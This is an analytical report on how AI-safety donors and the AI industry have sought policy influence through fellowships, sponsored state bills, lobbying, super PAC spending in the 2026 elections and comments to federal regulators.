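Politico published the best-known of these investigations on 13 October 2023. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that a little-known non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows with money from Open Philanthropy. The foundation had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the foundation, said that Horizon's founders began the scheme as its consultants until they could set up their own organisation. He said that even while they were consultants, Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows.

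Horizon fellows worked in offices with influence over AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for advanced AI with Josh Hawley, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

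All this was legal. According to Bordelon, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain. He described the scheme as the AI industry placing its staff in Congress. That description was imprecise, since Open Philanthropy is a foundation, though Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that paying through Horizon hid where the money came from, and wanted full disclosure.

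Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", while adding that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The wording shows that the fellowship's founding donor had catastrophic risks in mind, but it doesn't prove that anyone screened applicants.

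Bordelon could not establish what the fellows changed. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing. Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides supervised his fellow, and Young's spokesperson said his fellow had little to do with AI. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom it had since hired, had mostly worked on a law about computer chips and research.

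A fellow's influence is most likely to show in licensing, but Blumenthal had heard that idea from others. Sam Altman had recommended licences to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023. A month earlier, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, had emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several policy groups, saying he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND told Bordelon he did this because the proposal was not final. Congress did not enact licensing, despite support from Altman, Alstott and perhaps a fellow.

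Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's blueprint for AI rights, worried instead that Congress would legislate on technology once and then lose interest, so attention to distant risks might use up the only chance to deal with bias or privacy. That has not happened so far. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which addresses a present harm, sexual deepfakes. It has still passed no law against catastrophic risks.

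### Horizon after 2023

Horizon has grown a good deal. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A recruitment notice, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni. In its review of 2025, which Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes, Horizon reported that its programmes had helped over 150 people into technology policy in three years. Fellows earn between $78,000 and $190,000 or more, according to a Horizon job advertisement.

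Horizon received $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to tax filings cited in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from individual donors. The filings don't name those donors, so for nearly half of the total, the public still can't get the disclosure that Skaggs wanted.

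Horizon says it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the ideological spectrum, and that host offices decide what fellows do. The party balance partly supports this, but a group that wanted influence whoever won the next election would also aim for that balance. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation of AI.

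The newspaper's strongest example is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced computer chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, as do many Republicans with no ties to the movement. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate added the measure to its annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it in December 2025 after Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, lobbied against it.

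Fellows may have more effect through their later careers than through any one bill. The donor adviser Founders Pledge reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every Horizon fellow had found a placement, and that all who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Because every fellow was placed, the programme is harder to evaluate, as there are no rejected placements to compare with the accepted ones. A researcher would need a list of offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one, to compare their bills and questions with those of offices that got one. Horizon probably has the records to make this list.

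### Older fellowships, and fellows whom companies pay for

Outside groups have placed experts in Congress for half a century. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sent its first congressional fellows in 1973, and scientific societies have paid for most fellows since. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, founded TechCongress after struggling to find technical advice, and it has placed 140 technologists. He modelled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's scheme for health professionals, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

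In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also supporting six AI fellows in Congress through the AAAS. By Stretton's standard this is a clearer breach than Horizon's, because AI rules would bind several of those companies directly. The AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. Open Philanthropy used almost the same words about Horizon, so an official who discounts one assurance should also discount the other.

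Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress and the AAAS as other organisations with similar schemes. Horizon has given grants to both organisations, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, so they are no longer entirely separate from it.

Accounts differ on how much a junior fellow can do. According to Fox News, Jason Matheny told an effective altruism forum in 2017 that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence". Victoria Houed, who held a TechCongress fellowship in the House Speaker's office, told Roll Call that rank, committee and length of service matter more in Congress "than whether or not you have good ideas". But she also worked on a broadband bill and helped to write an antitrust report. Neither account describes a typical case, because Matheny was recruiting and Houed was recalling her time in one unusually senior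 office.

Congress takes free experts because it has few of its own. It set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which produced about 750 reports before Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts the office's last annual budget at $22 million and quotes an estimate that a replacement would cost about $100 million. Horizon's recorded grants averaged $10 million a year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers private fellowships broadly good but asks why Congress relies on the technology sector for brainpower when it "can just hire it itself". Until it does, congressional offices that turn away donor-funded fellows may end up depending on lobbyists, who work for clients.

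### RAND and the 2023 executive order

There is evidence for RAND, but not for Horizon, that advisers contributed to the wording of a government decision. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered many subjects. Section 4 included a duty to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Matheny told a meeting of RAND staff that the institute's work had contributed to new export limits and a major forthcoming White House order, which Biden signed days later, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had supplied expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. RAND's denial covered only Matheny's own role, so the two statements are compatible.

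Politico had gone further in December 2023, reporting that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House substantial written drafts of the AI executive order, especially for Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz relied on that article in a September 2024 letter demanding an explanation from Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee released (2024). Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel on 19 September 2023. That overlap is weaker evidence of Alstott's influence than it looks, because White House staff had been working on the order since at least July, and he may have been recommending what he already knew was in the draft.

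Cruz opposed the order, and his letter has mistakes. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, which it is not. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, though Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But Matheny was on the trust while RAND was helping with the order. RAND said at the time that it had reviewed the position and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee".

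Open Philanthropy made large gifts to RAND and left Matheny to decide how to spend them. It gave $5.5 million in April 2023 for a policy training programme and research on emerging technology, then $10.5 million, part of which went to a graduate school and a centre on China. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) record two more gifts of $2.5 million each. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a further $6 million for that center. These five gifts total $27 million.

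RAND had more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, so the two gifts of 2023 came to less than 5% of a year's income. But that percentage understates their importance to RAND's AI work, because a chief executive can use discretionary money to build a new team that no government client has ordered. RAND says it does not let funders influence its findings, but a donor who picks a leader with similar views has little need to influence them.

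RAND's influence on Section 4 is therefore documented, though only RAND and the former White House staff know how much of RAND's text survived. There is no evidence that RAND caused the order itself. The White House had already announced in July 2023 that an executive order was coming, and had persuaded seven companies to promise safety tests.

Benjamin Buchanan's case shows how easily a funding tie can look stronger than it is. Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. While working in the White House, he brought in Buchanan from the centre under the 1970 law, and Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports to China. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports from official papers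 that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers paid him rather than the centre's donors. The newspaper also notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, and Buchanan says he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and replaced it three days later, according to Briefing Papers' *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). Section 4 had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. The Biden administration had also created an institute for testing models alongside the order, and it continued under a new name without the word "safety".

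The other side has held posts with far more authority than a fellowship in a Senate office. David Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI in January 2025, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser under him. The AI Action Plan lists Sacks as one of its three authors, so he certainly influenced it. He didn't cause the revocation of Biden's AI executive order, because the Republican platform had already promised it in July 2024.

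### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

On 13 April 2023 the *Financial Times* published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. Hogarth wrote that a few companies were racing towards a technology that could make humanity obsolete, without understanding what they were building. He suggested that governments confine the most dangerous research to a single secure facility, which he called the Island, and stop companies from attempting it elsewhere. On 18 June the British government named him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, a post from which he could act on his warning.

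Ministers announced the taskforce in March, before Hogarth's essay appeared, and at first talked mainly about building up Britain's own AI capability. By June they were describing its purpose as safety research. The essay may have contributed to that change, but so may Sunak's meeting with the heads of the AI companies. Sunak had already announced the safety summit when the government chose Hogarth, so it more likely chose him because it had already turned towards safety. The essay plausibly influenced that choice by making him an obvious candidate.

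Hogarth's appointment probably mattered more than his essay. He recruited researchers from universities and AI companies, and the taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and the group that later became METR. The taskforce's staff prepared demonstrations of AI risks for the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as its chair.

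Hogarth's investments were an obvious conflict of interest, since as chair he could help or harm the companies the taskforce tested. The government said he had agreed to several measures, including selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or work on making them safe. He remained a partner in a venture capital firm. Selling the shares removed the most direct way to profit from his decisions, but not the influence of his friendships in the industry or the opinions that got him the job. Sacks also sold some holdings, but the White House gave him waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping other technology investments, so the British arrangement was stricter on this point.

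Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute and its chair. It promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill to create them by the end of 2025. In February 2025 it renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute and directed it more towards crime and national security. According to Transformer, the institute is still important enough that the government exempts it from the usual limits on civil service pay. But companies have no legal duty to submit their models to it, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most had not given it access before release, though several did later. The Island, the boldest proposal in Hogarth's essay, was never adopted.

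### Sponsored bills in California and New York

State bills leave better evidence than private advice does. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps write it, then lobbies for it and is publicly named as its sponsor. SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, had three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice (now Encode AI), and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that works on economic policy.

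Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047, so the sponsors seem to have helped a willing legislator rather than changed his mind. They were still unusually influential, because few state legislators were then writing bills about AI catastrophes and the sponsors supplied technical knowledge that Wiener's staff lacked.

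OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. Some opponents also attacked Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, over his stake in an AI testing company. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 Wiener made many of them. He dropped a proposed state agency and a provision that would have let the attorney general sue a company for careless safety practices before any harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company with close ties to the safety movement had helped weaken the movement's main bill, which doesn't fit the idea that the two were following a single plan.

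The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He asked a panel of academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill and had just founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2025 the panel nevertheless recommended public safety disclosures, reports of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

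New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. The bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on replacing much of the text with language close to California's before she signed it that December. Leading the Future opposed Bores when he ran for Congress after he sponsored the bill.

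| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and keep the ability to shut models down | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
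| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The advocates won two binding laws, but the governors removed or refused the parts that would have cost companies most. Olson and Stigler would have expected this. A developer with $500 million in revenue can easily afford to publish a framework, and the largest companies had already promised to do so. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

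The laws would probably not exist in this form without the advocates. Encode AI and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. New York then copied much of SB 53's language. The panel can plausibly take credit for the details, since SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower bill until the panel reported. But Newsom appointed the panel only because he had vetoed a bill that the advocates had helped to write and needed to propose something else.

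### Fellowships for journalists

Donors have also paid for reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters for three months, then places them in newsrooms for nine. Host newsrooms have included CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*, and most fellows earn between $75,000 and $120,000, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. The center's funders, listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, include Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's money.

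The Tarbell Center is about to become a much larger funder. It will spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on mainstream and independent coverage of AI, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). The first grant, of $480,000, supports *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Newton also writes the newsletter Platformer.

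Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it selects them for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". When NBC published a fellow's work, it disclosed that the centre paid the reporter's salary and took money from the Future of Life Institute. Both details come from the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. If newsrooms and donors keep to this policy, no donor can kill or rewrite an article, but the money can still affect how many reporters cover AI and who they are. A newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will publish more about AI, and if the fellow was already worried about the technology, that worry may affect which stories the fellow proposes.

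Whether it does is an open question that a researcher could easily test. The fellows' articles are public, unlike a Senate aide's advice, so readers could compare them with articles by other AI reporters at the same newsrooms without being told which are which. AI companies fund newsrooms too. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft committed up to $10 million in cash and credits to a Lenfest Institute programme that helps American newspapers adopt AI. The programme's fellows build tools and don't cover the industry, so the risk is different, but a newspaper that depends on a company's software may hesitate to investigate that company.

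Tarbell's closest tie is to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that is one of its projects. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and says that funders do not influence its editorial decisions. Transformer's article on the knowledge gap in Congress, which treats fellowships as a partial remedy, therefore comes from a publication whose main funder helped to create Horizon. The article does mention criticism of such fellowships' links to the technology industry. Readers can easily check its figures on the Office of Technology Assessment against public records, but they should give less weight to its judgement about which fellowships deserve a mention, because that is harder to check.

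## Lobbying, campaign and rulemaking records on both sides

Private advice rarely leaves a public record, but American law requires lobbyists and election committees to report their spending, and agencies usually publish the comments they receive. These records only partly support the safety advocates' complaint that industry outspends them. In the 2026 elections, the main safety network spent about as much as its main opponent, but technology companies also put money into lobbying, state politics and the president's super PAC.

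### Lobbying totals and what they leave out

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia's total for the first nine months of the year was $6.04 million. Anthropic's was $5.64 million and OpenAI's was $3.75 million, based on adding these third-quarter figures to the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

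Three years earlier, Anthropic had only just registered to lobby and reported spending at least $50,000 in the same quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older technology companies still spend more. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

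Even these totals are uncertain. The Project On Government Oversight put the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at about $7.5 million, but their own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's. Double counting may also contribute, since a company's total normally includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms also file reports.

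The safety side's spending is harder to total because its groups report separately, and much of what their donors pay for, such as research and fellowships, isn't legally lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI's political arm, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation, which is plainly wrong about elections. His claim is also doubtful about lobbying, because Anthropic has supported some AI laws and spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, though nobody can say how much of Anthropic's spending went towards stricter rules. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing can list a bill without showing whether the company supported it, and that spending on a subject doesn't show that the company got what it wanted.

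The law leaves out a good deal more:

- People who spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying generally don't have to register.
- Filings name the chamber or agency that lobbyists contacted, but not the officials they met, and they don't divide the spending by subject.
- Testimony, public comments and written answers to an official's request for specific information don't count as lobbying contacts.
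- Advertisements urging the public to contact Congress don't count under the lobbying law's own definition.

The lobbying figures could therefore omit RAND's help with Biden's executive order, since RAND says it supplied analysis when officials asked. They could also omit a chief executive's occasional conversation with the president. The records are a fair guide to how fast company lobbying has grown, but they don't reliably show which side has better access.

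### Leading the Future and Public First

Election records are more detailed. Leading the Future reported raising $125 million, but its federal filings show receipts of just under $76 million up to 14 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, so the larger figure evidently included pledges. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, so three households provided nearly all of the committee's money.

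The super PAC passed most of this to sister committees, including Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Their advertisements seldom mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns that the AI super PACs paid for. One campaign told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior".

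Two former members of Congress, Chris Stewart and Brad Carson, founded the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that may lobby and do some election work without publicly naming its donors. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on condition that none of the money influenced a candidate's election, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the group's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

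By April, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its own super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reasoned that this money must have come from unnamed donors, because Anthropic had barred its gift from that use. The group passed nearly $10 million more to a linked super PAC in the next quarter, for a total of about $15 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's condition also restricts the group less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for general advocacy lets the group spend more of its other money on elections.

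Transformer found Leading the Future more open because the super PAC names all its donors, although its sister non-profit does not. Transformer's main funder supports much of the safety field, so Transformer's criticism of a safety group deserves extra weight. But Leading the Future is less open about where its money goes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

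The results in the table come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $25 million each | Anthropic, $40 million, barred from election use |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
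| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in support |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These spending figures total at least $117 million, while a tracker that Stan cites shows AI super PACs spending $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker probably leaves out overheads, gifts to allied committees, and state races such as Florida's election for governor, on which Leading the Future spent $2 million.

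On either basis, Leading the Future did not clearly outspend the safety network, but the wider technology industry has more money in politics. Meta alone announced $65 million for state-level contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The advocates can fairly say that the industry as a whole outspends them, but not that their own spending is small.

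### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, who helped write New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Counting other safety groups, super PACs spent $19 million supporting him, more than twice Leading the Future's $8 million, according to Fortune (2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote and told the AI companies on election night that he would not take his cues from either side.

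Leading the Future kept Bores, who wrote an AI law, out of Congress, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group gained little on policy from the result itself. Brockman also dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilised safety advocates, and Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

A campaign like this could discourage other politicians from sponsoring AI bills, even if it changes nothing in the district. The loss also limits how much power critics can plausibly attribute to the safety donors. The donors had twice as much money as their opponents, in a Democratic city where the winner shared many of their concerns, but they could not elect their best-known ally.

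### Why winning candidates prove little

Leading the Future backed 41 winners to Public First's ten, but it spent heavily on safe seats. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it will average about 43 winners out of 48.

Backing favourites can greatly inflate a super PAC's win rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose methods Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

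Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Their largest late expense was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

Graham's defeat doesn't prove the money was useless, either. Democrats did well across the country (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), so she might have lost by more without the advertisements. The same national swing may have helped Public First's candidates, including Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Voters' dislike of AI and data centres probably helped him more than any super PAC did.

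Across all issues, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 House and Senate races with two candidates, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). The spending may have decided some of those races, but donors also prefer candidates who look likely to win. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), Montana Republican Al Olszewski blamed his primary defeat on $877,000 of advertising from an AI super PAC. He lost by 30 points, which advertising alone is unlikely to explain.

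Money probably matters most in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't rely on party labels. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for roughly that reason and spent $27 million on them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A researcher could estimate the effect by matching primaries that looked alike before the spending began, then comparing those where the networks spent money with those where they didn't.

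Helping a candidate win an election also doesn't guarantee their vote on a bill. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, now calls for federal safeguards on AI. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. The experiment on congressional donors suggests that the money may have helped secure meetings with both men, but it did not determine their public positions.

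Leading the Future needs less from Congress than Public First does. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That means 41 senators can block a federal law. But Leading the Future needs 60 votes itself when it wants Congress to override state laws.

### How totals for "doomers" get inflated

Critics often add up everything that safety-minded donors have given. The most prominent figure comes from David Sacks, who alleges a $1 billion plot. The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, has published its own large total for AI "doomers". Anyone using such a figure should check what each gift was for.

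Counting all of Open Philanthropy's grants would greatly overstate its spending on AI policy. In 2021 alone, it set aside $300 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly fight malaria and other causes of early death in poor countries. Adding that to the $330 million it had spent on AI risks by autumn 2023 would nearly double the total, although none of the health money went to AI policy. Even the $330 million overstates its political spending, because much of it paid for technical research.

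The same mistake inflates totals for the other side. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mainly to help Republicans. Only $75 million of that $166 million went to Leading the Future. The Brockmans gave it half of their money and gave the other half to Trump's own super PAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*. That second gift may also win goodwill on AI policy, so a careful total would include it but list it separately.

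Each side counts some of the same money against the other. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups, and names Anthropic among the donors. A critic of the safety movement would count Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action as "doomer" money. Both descriptions are defensible, but adding the two sides' totals would count those gifts twice.

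Transfers between committees create a similar problem. Leading the Future's filings through mid-October show $52 million in disbursements, including $47 million to other committees. Adding the sister committees' advertising to that $52 million would count much of the same money twice.

### Who supplies evidence to regulators

Lobbying and election figures show who pays for influence, but finding out what people tell the government requires reading public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined what evidence people cite when federal agencies ask for views on AI. They expected that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical material, a form of capture in which the regulated industry controls the information.

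The researchers collected 40 dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information, from ten agencies. Each docket had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments, and 2,664 remained after the researchers removed those shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and attachments without usable text. They then used an AI model to extract the citations and checked its work against 101 comments that people had marked by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on the usual measure that combines missed and false citations.

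The table shows how often each group cited each kind of source, compared with businesses writing comments of the same length. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
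| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. Businesses mostly cited websites. Their trade associations cited far more law and government material, so companies may leave the formal case to them.

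Self-citation was common in every group. Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but just 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%). These 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An organisation's sector is therefore a poor guide to whether its comment draws on independent evidence, and officials should look at the particular organisation instead.

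Preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 42% of the research that commenters cited. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this difference between businesses and universities as something to investigate in later work. Their count of self-citations is more complete for research papers than for websites, so it may miss many companies' citations of their own blogs.

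The study casts doubt on the idea that companies swamp regulators with citations. It is much weaker evidence on whether safety advocates are better informed, because its civil society category also includes groups that work on privacy, copyright or free markets. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options that officials consider. That goes beyond their data, since they did not record which policies the comments supported, and a group could cite 50 papers that all favour one policy.

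Comments that supply evidence may also fail to influence a decision. Many of the 40 dockets never led to a regulation, so there was often no final text to compare with the comments. Tran and colleagues discuss a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments accompanied no change in the binding text. Agencies may mention comments mainly to protect a rule in court. Tran and colleagues also cite research finding that businesses have an outsized effect on final rules. If so, companies might cite less and still persuade agencies through their practical information or private meetings. Even when a final rule includes a change that a commenter requested, the agency may have already planned it or heard the same request from someone else.

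### The vote on state AI laws

In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz supported federal limits on state rules, while Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium.

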